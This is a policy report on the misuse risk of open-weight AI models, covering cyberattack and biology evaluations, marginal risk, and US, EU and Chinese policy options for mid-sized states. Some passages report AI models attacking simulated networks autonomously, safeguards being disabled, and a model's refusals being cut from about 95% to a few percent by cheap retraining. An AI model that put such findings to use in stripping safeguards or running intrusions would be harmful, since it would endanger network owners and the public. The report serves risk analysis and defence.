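*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports similar results. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it at the end of 2025, and closed models began solving challenges a few months later. K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular thinks K3 had enough security knowledge but was less reliable than the best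 closed models over long operations.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the next step

By December, an open model had matched a leading closed model in cyberattack tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's newer model with the one that Anthropic had released to selected partners in June. Both models had the same tools and attacked three new simulated networks, all better protected than The Last Ones. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) explains that every machine on the smallest network had real-time antivirus software and that its designers had disabled weaker login methods. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi as Moonshot supplied it. Kimi refused no requests, and it did as well as Mythos 5 even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training data.

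*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on the smallest network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since Kimi's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. A successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost as much, an attacker would spend about $140 for each success.

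Moonshot published the weights 148 days, or just under five months, after Mythos 5 came out. AISI says this gap has broadly held since July. The level of capability that anyone can download has risen, but the tests still leave out much that real attackers face. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* notes that the test networks had no cloud services, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

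Neither model broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, but two closed models from OpenAI did. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route in, so the models had to find their own. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. A set-up error gave the models a head start, and the models' safeguards were off.

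Irregular also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy FrontierCyber challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category. K3 had solved none at any level.

If open models lag by four to seven months, counting from December, they would gain this ability between April and July 2027, or slightly earlier because the OpenAI models are older than the tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also expects open models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. The US remote-access rule could delay that by slowing Chinese developers.

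### Biological risks

The evidence on biology is harder to interpret than the evidence on hacking. Researchers can test directly whether an attack on a simulated network works, but they can't test directly whether a model would help someone cause an outbreak, so they measure steps that might lead to one.

One way to estimate what a model adds to an attacker's capabilities is to ask it sensitive questions and record how often it answers. NIST found that GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks did not help much and often made its answers less detailed. These results describe the model as Z.ai released it, and someone who removed its refusals would get more from it. However, NIST scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct,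 so a confident wrong answer would have counted as a safeguard failure even though it might have set an attacker back.

Uplift studies measure how much AI helps people in practice. Researchers give one group of volunteers an AI model and another only the internet, then compare how well they do the same task. In a study reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI asked people with no scientific training to write a plan for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9).

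Odds are easy to misread. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times as many people. The plausible range would run from 41% to 66%. (The 20% is only an illustration.)

To turn a feasible plan into a weapon, a malicious novice would still need considerable practical laboratory skill, and would have to obtain materials and equipment without attracting attention. But AISI found that models had become better than human experts at helping people fix experiments that go wrong, which is the kind of help a novice would need most. A model could remove the hardest obstacle if that obstacle is knowledge, but otherwise even a large improvement in written plans might barely change the danger. Experts disagree about which obstacle is hardest, and experiments that could settle the question would be slow and partly unethical.

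AISI's report covered frontier models up to October 2025. NIST found that GLM-5.2 has about the same general ability as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. An open model could therefore now give as much help as the models AISI studied, unless its developer removed the relevant knowledge from the training data. This is an inference from general test scores. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 did not cover biology.

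### Marginal risk in three releases

Marginal risk is the difference between two situations:

**marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it**

Even without the release, attackers could use older open models, jailbroken closed models, stolen accounts on closed services, and ordinary hacking tools. Another developer might also publish an equally good model a few months later, in which case the release adds only the extra harm that attackers do with it before then. Nobody can calculate precisely how much harm attackers would do with or without the release, but comparing the two helps to distinguish releases that otherwise look alike.

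Switzerland's national model, Apertus, is far less capable than frontier models. It adds almost nothing to the danger of cyberattacks, because an attacker who can download Kimi K3.1 Pro has no reason to hack with Apertus. It might help a little with fraud in a language that other models write badly, such as Romansh, because a convincing letter from a fake bank depends more on good Romansh than on coding ability. A model that a state had trained on specialised biological data could also be dangerous even if its general score were low.

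A second kind of release is a model about as capable as the best open ones. It adds little if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, but it may be cheaper or easier to run. For the price of one GLM-5.2 run on AISI's simulated network, an attacker could buy almost 39 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A lower price matters most for attacks that criminals can repeat against thousands of targets. Amazon's Ergo is slightly less capable than K3.1 Pro but runs on a smaller server.

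If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last open one, each developer can truthfully say that its own release added very little. After ten such releases, attackers have a much better model, even though no single developer's decision looked risky. A government that cares about the total should also compare each release with a fixed point, such as the open models of a year ago.

Releasing weights adds the most risk when the model becomes the most capable open one, as K3.1 Pro did in November. Until then, anyone who wanted an AI system as good at hacking as Mythos 5 needed Anthropic's approval, another restricted or safeguarded model, or stolen access. Kimi K3 was available, but in July it had failed to reach code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The K3.1 Pro weights made greater hacking ability permanently available to everyone. However, AISI ran its tests through an online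 service and met no refusals there, so a criminal could have had the same help without the weights. The weights would mainly have given that criminal secrecy, along with the certainty that Moonshot could not later fix the safeguards or close the account.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had made it pointless to restrict the best closed ones. He was probably wrong at the time, because the July tests showed closed models still far ahead. By November he was right about Mythos 5, though not about GPT-6 Astra. Restricting a closed model seems to delay attackers by several months, which may be enough time to mount a useful defence. A commentary from RUSI, the London defence institute, likewise treats Mythos as the first of a class of models that will probably spread, rather than a single model that someone could contain.

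### What attackers have actually done

Real attacks have increased much less than the test scores. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they did not take this as evidence of safety. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate but that attacks had not risen comparably. They still had not in early November, when Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned that an unprecedented rise might come within months. He was concerned that attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale without any new methods (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

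Data Governance Signal's headlines include three more worrying reports from later that month. On 24 November, the NCSC warned of a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that used modified versions of security testers' own tools. CrowdStrike reported that a group linked to China had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations, and Google reported that attackers were using stolen credentials for language models. None of the three headlines attributes the attacks to open weights. Attackers who use stolen credentials are using a hosted model, so the provider can cut them off once it notices.

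Public reports probably undercount the misuse of open models. A closed provider can search its usage records and publish what it finds, but no provider has records of a model run on an attacker's own server. Investigators also often cannot tell from the damage which model helped, if any did. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that open models have done little harm. It is better evidence that they have not yet caused a large increase in the total number of attacks, since victims would have noticed the increase whichever model was responsible.

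Several things could explain the gap between tests and attacks. AISI's simulated attacks begin after the attacker has gained access, while a real criminal has to get in, avoid detection, and make money from the break-in. Many criminals also do well with stolen passwords and known flaws, so they may see little reason to learn a new system. They may also be slow to adopt new models. K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only a month when AISI published its results.

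Most attackers will use models made by others. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports the NCSC's view that only highly capable states have the resources to build their own AI for attacks. Those states would lose little if developers stopped publishing weights. Criminal gangs and poorer states have fewer alternatives, so a new leading open-weight model adds more to their capabilities.

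### Defenders use the same models

The skills that help an attacker find a flaw in software also help its owner find and fix it first. Moonshot argues in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) that open models let more organisations check their own systems, including old ones that get little attention. A ministry can also use an open model to search confidential code for flaws, or to analyse an attack, as Hugging Face did in July.

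Finding a flaw is only part of the defender's work. Dave Chismon of the NCSC, whose argument Martin reported in September, points out that an attack gives a clear signal when it succeeds, so an automated system can keep trying until it gets one. A defensive system has no comparable signal. It also acts on machines that people are using, and a bad update or firewall rule can shut down the service it was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it, whereas an attacker who fails can usually try again.

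Chismon concludes that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He recommends starting with low-risk work, such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts. Searching code for flaws is also low-risk, because a false alarm wastes time but breaks nothing. Open models help defenders most with these tasks. They do much less to speed up the testing and installation of fixes, which is often the slow part.

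### The lag as time to prepare

If a closed model can find a software flaw several months before an open one can, defenders with access to the closed model can use that time to find the flaw first. The software's maker can then write a fix, and users can install it before everyone is able to exploit the flaw. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for this reason.

Defenders have little time. With Mythos 5, they had at most 148 days. If they had found a flaw on the first day and the software's maker had taken 90 days to publish a fix, users would have had 58 days to install it. An office that updates its systems monthly would have met that deadline, but one that updates them twice a year could easily have missed it.

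Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. ExploitBench tests this by giving the model both the patch and the vulnerable program. In July, the best closed models achieved arbitrary code execution for about half of the flaws. Once open models can do this regularly, an office that is slow to install patches will be in danger soon after each one is released.

Many defenders do not get the full lag. The EU agency ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, so it had nine weeks at most before anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability. A mid-sized state outside Anthropic's partner programme may have had no time with the restricted model. Such a state still benefits when partners find and fix flaws in widely used software such as Linux, but nobody else will check the program that its land registry commissioned 15 years ago.

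The lag also matters less to a state whose systems are easy to attack. A well-defended state can watch for an open model that breaks into something like Zero Energy. For a state with small, neglected networks, the important date was probably July 2026, when Kimi K3 completed the attack on The Last Ones. Attackers do not need to wait for further progress at the frontier, though such progress makes that state's position worse. The NCSC warned in its assessment of the threat up to 2027 that poor security would almost certainly give criminals and state-linked groups more opportunities to misuse AI.

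A state in this position can download K3.1 Pro without asking anyone, and should use it to search its own code for flaws. But its attackers get the model on the same day, and the state probably has too few engineers to fix everything the model finds. Until it has more engineers, it will gain most from ordinary measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as installing updates within days, disconnecting unneeded services, and limiting what each account can do.

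## The policy debate over releasing highly capable weights

When a government says it supports open models, it may mean that it runs weights that are already public, publishes its own model, or wants companies to remain free to publish weights close to the frontier. Both sides of the debate often treat these three positions as one, although some help attackers far more than others.

### Three acts and their risks

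A tax office that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse, because attackers can download the model whether or not the office does. Government use might encourage the developer to release more models, but this effect is probably weak because the developer earns nothing directly from copies that others host.

When a state publishes its own model, the added risk depends on what the model can do that other public models cannot. Apertus can do very little that they cannot, so publishing it adds little risk. A state would add much more if its cybersecurity agency trained the best open model on a private collection of attack techniques and published the result. South Korea will also have to consider how much risk publication would add if its planned frontier project overtakes the leading Chinese open models.

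A state can add the most risk by defending other developers' right to publish near-frontier weights. If its support helps a company publish a model far more capable than any other open model, attackers everywhere gain new abilities at once. One mid-sized state will seldom decide the outcome, but the possible harm is far greater than any harm Ticino's translation tool could cause.

| What the state does | Example | Added risk of misuse |
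|---|---|---|
| Runs weights that are already public | Ticino's translation tool | Almost none |
| Publishes its own model | Apertus | Very little, unless the model can do something dangerous that other public models cannot |
| Defends others' right to publish near-frontier weights | Opposing limits on release in an international forum | Potentially large, if it helps to bring about a release |

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July 2026, argues that open weights let organisations control their own data and adapt models to their needs, and then asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The control is real, but a ministry also gets it from an open model that is a year behind the frontier. It therefore supports the case for near-frontier releases only where the ministry needs near-frontier ability, mostly for cyber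 defence.

### Concentrated power

One argument for openness is that only a few companies make the best models, so they can raise prices, decide what their models refuse to do, and lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Once weights are public, any company with enough chips can offer the same model, so dissatisfied customers can switch providers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) puts three providers' share of American companies' API use at roughly 88%. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models.

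The argument holds for hosting, as Umans AI showed when it offered K3 on the day of its release. It is weaker for model development and chip supply. Most companies that can run a published model still could not make the next one. Only a handful of companies make the leading open models, and they buy their chips from even fewer suppliers.

### Outside inspection

Supporters of openness also compare open models with open-source software, where anyone can examine the code, more people checking it find more faults, and somebody fixes them. The comparison holds for finding faults. CrowdStrike could test DeepSeek-R1 without external filters only because it had the weights, and most methods for finding backdoors also require the weights.

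Flaws are harder to fix in open-weight models than in open-source software. When programmers repair a flaw in Linux and users install the update, attackers can no longer exploit it on those machines. If a developer discovers that its open model gives dangerous help, it can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

Outsiders can also inspect a closed model if the developer allows it, as Anthropic did when Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards. But the developer chooses the inspectors, and it rarely chooses an agency from a mid-sized state. Publishing the weights gives such an agency access it would probably not get otherwise.

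### Defenders and smaller states

The industry letter's signatories argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability. Few people dispute that, but publishing a model's weights gives attackers the same model on the same day. A developer could instead give defenders early access to a closed model, though in 2026 such access reached the EU's cybersecurity agency months late. The case for open release is therefore strongest for defenders who lack this access, and it would weaken if developers of closed models gave it to more of them.

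A state with its own copy of the weights cannot lose the model to a foreign order, and the June shutdown made this argument for open release much more persuasive. But the state keeps this protection even if no developer ever publishes weights again. Future releases matter because a copy goes out of date, though a state that needs a model only for letters and translation can accept limits on the most dangerous releases and lose little independence.

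### The argument that one country's ban is futile

Even people who worry about misuse may oppose a national ban on open releases because developers in other countries would keep releasing models. In Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Michael Schiffer argues that limits on American releases probably would not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. As evidence of China's lead, he cites Chinese models' 41% share of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face.

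He is right about most American open models. If Washington had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, attackers would have lost little, because they could have used the more capable K3.1 Pro. His argument fails for a model much more capable than any open one. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6 Astra, attackers would get hacking abilities that no Chinese company had yet given them, so an American ban on that release would protect people until a competitor published a comparable model.

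The argument that restrictions are futile also depends on what China does. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines a July speech in Shanghai in which Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for ensuring "security and controllability". Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two. China's draft export catalogue would let officials stop particular releases. If both governments restricted the most dangerous models, almost nobody else could publish an equivalent. The futility argument is therefore much stronger against one government acting alone than against seeking an agreement.

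### The case for restriction

Supporters of restricting release argue that nobody can reverse it, whereas a developer that waits can still publish later. Attackers also gain access immediately, while defenders need time to find flaws, write fixes and install them. Finally, the harm can fall on people in other countries who neither published the model nor used it. A small state's hospital may suffer an attack made possible by a decision in Beijing or Seattle in which its government had no say. Supporters of restriction conclude that a developer should not decide alone whether to release a model.

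The first step is true, but an irreversible release is dangerous only if the model can do serious harm, and waiting deprives everyone who would have used it well. The second step is true of access to models, though by early November 2026 attacks had not risen nearly as fast as test scores. The third step applies to many technologies, including closed models and badly written software, and people abroad share the benefits of a release as well as the harm.

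The case for restricting a model depends heavily on whether victims could recover from its misuse. A hospital can restore its records from backups after a cyberattack, although patients may suffer in the meantime, but nobody could undo an epidemic. The case is therefore much stronger if the model would give a novice real help with a biological weapon than if it only writes better phishing emails, even though researchers are less certain how much models help with biology.

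### Who takes which side

More than 200 organisations have signed the industry letter. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Companies from smaller states also signed, including Canada's Cohere and Finland's Nokia. Many signatories have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and others host open models or build products on them.

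Anthropic did not sign. It sells closed models, so it also has a commercial interest, and declining to sign does not amount to calling for a ban. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace.

Brookings opposes both American rules that penalise open models and a ban on Chinese ones. It compares such a ban to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice for American buyers while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. That will be difficult because users can retrain whatever a developer publishes, and K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 even though Moonshot had filtered its training data.

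Few critics of open release want to ban open weights altogether. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has come close, comparing the publication of large models to selling nuclear weapons at a Radio Shack. Özcan and colleagues take the more typical position that developers should publish a model only when they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They point out that, because the industry has no common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

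### US policy before Kimi K3

In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open models instead of restricting them. The agency thought there was too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but wanted officials to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it. The Biden administration had ordered the report the year before.

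The NTIA's main geopolitical worry, described in the report chapter *Geopolitical Considerations*, was that China could use American open models to improve its military and get around chip controls. At the time, many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. Washington's main worry now is almost the reverse. The agency also hoped that open models would strengthen alliances, and listed South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland among the economies that actively supported open models.

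The Trump administration took office six months later. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it went further and encouraged American companies to publish model weights. By then, Chinese companies were publishing the weights of strong models.

### The threat of sanctions and the industry letter

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, the White House alleged that the company had improperly used Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to make it, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that covert distillation on an industrial scale could lead to sanctions or a place on the Entity List, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Americans need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to companies on that list. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge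 and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

This dispute was about how Moonshot made K3 and had little to do with whether its weights were dangerous. Sanctions might slow the company's next model, but they could not withdraw the K3 weights already released. Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it published GLM-5.2. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 takes effect much earlier in the process, by limiting the chips that Chinese companies can rent for training.

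The industry letter came out two days after the accusation and, as Fortune (2026) notes, a week after Moonshot unveiled K3. Besides opposing early restrictions, the signatories asked for cheaper access to computing for startups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets and tests. They also asked policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation, which many developers use on their own models, from the theft of a competitor's work.

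### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open models. Their committees began the investigation in April by writing to companies including Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The investigators also received classified briefings.

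Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the findings on three companies:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day.
- Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base from Moonshot, which became public only after an independent developer recognised it.
- DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use, by which it meant at least $5,000 in computing costs.

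In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compare these models to Huawei's telecom equipment, as Sharma does, and warn that removing the models could take years. Their own evidence partly undermines the comparison. DoorDash told them that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that most other uses could switch to another model almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The Anysphere case is more troubling, because customers who don't know which base model a product contains can't decide whether to accept that model.

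As evidence of misuse, the chairmen also cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model only five months older. Someone could cut the Z.ai model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The chairmen also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. That may be the clearest reported case so far of a serious attack with a Chinese open model. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models online, so the case is evidence about published weights only if the attacker ran a downloaded copy.

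The chairmen make 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the AI components in a product. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that, to create an alternative to Chinese models, they want American developers of open models to have access to federal computing and government agencies to use the resulting models.

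These measures could protect American agencies from hidden faults and from dependence on China. They would do little about misuse, because federal contracting rules would not stop criminals from using the models. The chairmen would restrict the use of weights that are already public, although this use adds almost no misuse risk. They would also help American companies publish stronger weights, which could increase that risk considerably.

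The contract rule could also affect other countries. A Singaporean company that sells software to an American agency might have to remove any model based on Qwen, including some versions of Singapore's own SEA-LION.

### American law and American proposals

Most of what Washington debated in 2026 was not law by early December:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| General federal ban on publishing weights | None |
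| Licences for advanced chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Sanctions or Entity List designations for distillation | Threatened in July 2026 |
| Support for US open models and publicity about the risks of Chinese ones | Bill in Congress |
| Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in the administration |
| Bar on Chinese models in federal contract work | Recommended by two committee chairs |

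Congress is advancing a bill meant to give the US an edge in open-source AI, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the administration is considering making companies such as Airbnb name the Chinese models they use on their websites. Three people told Reuters about the plan, but it was unclear whether it had much support.

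A ban on publishing weights would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the source code of encryption software was protected speech, partly because programmers use code to exchange ideas. People can't read ideas in weights as they can in source code, so a court might rule differently on weights.

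### How the EU AI Act treats open models

The European Union's AI Act is binding and places four main duties on the provider of a general-purpose model: keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The open-source exemption removes the first two duties, since a provider that publishes its model has already disclosed much of this information. The copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory.

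To qualify, a provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a ban on commercial use or a special licence for large users disqualifies a model. Apertus's Apache 2.0 licence meets this condition, but Kimi K3's licence probably does not, because large hosting businesses have to negotiate with Moonshot.

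The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause serious harm across the EU. Their providers must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are still needed when a model is open, because public documentation does not prevent misuse and the provider cannot withdraw the model after an incident. The Act allows providers to publish such a model, but they must deal with its risks first. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open models after release, and so emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand.

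The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can also designate a model below that level. The first Apertus took 6.74 × 10²⁴, about two-thirds of the threshold. A new model of the same size would cross the threshold after training on 24 trillion tokens, an amount the Swiss team might consider for Apertus 2.0. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the Act covers any provider that offers a model in the EU.

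Training computation is only a rough measure of danger. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less computation to train than Apertus, yet it was among the best open models in early 2026. K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Developers who train more efficiently or distil other models can make a more dangerous model without crossing it.

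The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Negotiations over amending the Act have centred on the "digital omnibus", which the Commission proposed in November 2025. Its main proposal was to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who receives welfare benefits. It did not change the open-source exemption or the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law, so a state should check the current figure before a large training run.

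### When a modifier becomes a provider

A state that modifies another developer's model can become a provider, since the Act's definition includes public authorities. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computation used to train the original model. If the model's size stays the same, a team adapting a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on another 5 trillion to become a provider. A typical national project uses 100 billion tokens, one-fiftieth of that amount. Even the 2 trillion extra tokens the Swiss team used for Apertus 1.5 would not have made another country a provider if it had done the work.

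Many developers do not disclose how much computation they used to train their models. In that case, the guidelines set the limit for adapting an ordinary model at 3.3 × 10²² operations, one-third of the level at which they normally begin to treat a model as general-purpose. Training a 32-billion-parameter base on about 174 billion tokens would reach this limit, so a large adaptation could make the state a provider, with duties covering only the changes it made. If the base has systemic risk and its computation is unknown, the limit is 100 times as high, but a state that crossed it would also take on the systemic-risk duties.

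If a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, for example in its licence, the guidelines treat a company that puts the model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider. A Polish firm that built on such a model would have to document training it had not done, and might also be breaking the licence.

### Could a mid-sized state enforce a ban?

A country that prohibits open weights while others allow them has to block foreign websites that host them, as the NTIA pointed out. Few democracies would want to build the necessary filters, and the filters would not work well. K3's 1.56-terabyte file takes about three and a half hours to download over a gigabit connection, and a small 18-gigabyte model fits on a cheap memory stick.

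Such a ban would mainly bind people who obey the law. Banks, universities and ministries would lose a tool for checking their own systems, while an attacker in another country could keep using it. A state could more easily control companies that rent out large models from data centres on its territory, because a server for K3 is expensive and hard to hide.

A state can also control what its own developers publish. Most mid-sized states have only a few laboratories that can train a large model, and the government often pays for their computers. It could require a test for dangerous capabilities as a condition of that funding. The test would cost little for a model like Apertus and would give the government a chance to stop a dangerous release.

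### What buying rules can achieve

A government has more influence through procurement than through censorship. It can refuse any product whose supplier will not name the base model, require tests in the national language, and require applications to work with a second model as well. The AI bill of materials that the House chairmen propose would be as useful to Poland as to the United States. These rules protect the state's own services from hidden faults and sudden changes, but they have no effect on attackers who use the same weights.

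They also put little pressure on developers. A ministry that downloads a model for free cannot threaten to stop paying. It has some influence if it buys the developer's hosted service, but one state's purchases are small. Ten governments with civil services the size of the one in the earlier cost example would together spend about $119 million a year on Moonshot's service, which might matter to a startup but not to a company as large as Alibaba.

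*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based partly on a June 2026 workshop, discusses whether middle powers could build a "third stack" from open models and varied hardware. This would work only if they agreed on common buying standards and pooled their purchasing power. According to the memo, serious difficulties are likely because each government would be tempted to leave the effort to others, and Washington might offer some of them separate deals to break up the group. Common rules on tests and disclosure would be a more modest start, and the United States would have less reason to object to them.

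### What smaller states have said in international forums

Smaller states have generally supported openness without saying how capable openly released models should be allowed to be. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public in a declaration that the United States and Britain did not sign. Özcan and colleagues criticise the declaration for not distinguishing advanced models from other AI.

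On 23 July 2026, ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include Canada, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and China, met in Chengdu. In a non-binding statement, they encouraged members to support open-source models that "employ strong security assurance through development and deployment" (APEC, 2026). An APEC forum on AI used the same words the next day. The condition is an improvement on the Paris declaration, but the ministers did not define security assurance or say who should check it. A developer could claim to meet the condition after running a few tests, while a critic could argue that no open-weight model can meet it after release.

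China, which hosted the meeting, also sponsors a new body based in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 to coordinate AI governance and give developing countries a larger share in the technology. Mid-sized states have a practical reason to take part, since Chinese companies publish most of the models they would build on. They also have reason to be cautious, because China could use the organisation to promote those companies. A member state could at least ask Beijing for early warning of a decision to stop publishing models, or of the coming release of a model with much greater hacking ability.

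Smaller states rarely raise the risk of misuse. The Stanford memo reports that debates about AI sovereignty in middle powers and emerging economies centre on dependence, market concentration and subordination to larger countries, and that participants tend to regard cyberattacks and biological threats as remote. The American order that shut off Fable 5 reinforced this focus. The order arose from a fear of dangerous capabilities, but most foreign reaction concerned Washington's "kill switch". The memo predicts that priorities will change if widely available models start to cause serious harm across borders, for example by disabling critical infrastructure, though the weights responsible would already be public by then.

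## Ways to give states control while limiting misuse

Several arrangements are meant to give states most of the control that open weights offer without giving criminals the same abilities. A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, test the model and delay its release, install a closed model on a state's own machines, or share weights only with approved recipients.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

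People can quickly retrain a model to stop refusing, because safety training usually hides dangerous knowledge without removing it. They can extract much less from a model that was never trained on the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program first searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged for review. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder version used a small language model in the last stage of training to identify the flagged documents that were harmless and keep them.

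Running the small model over the flagged documents took 0.83% as much computing as training. The computing this step needs depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model being trained, so the share would be about 0.08% for a model as large as Apertus 70B. At the Korean rental price, the step would cost roughly $31,000 for a $38 million training run.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about weapons-related biology, they did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not weaken the filter's effect,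 so a ministry that fine-tunes a filtered model to write letters probably won't restore the knowledge by accident.

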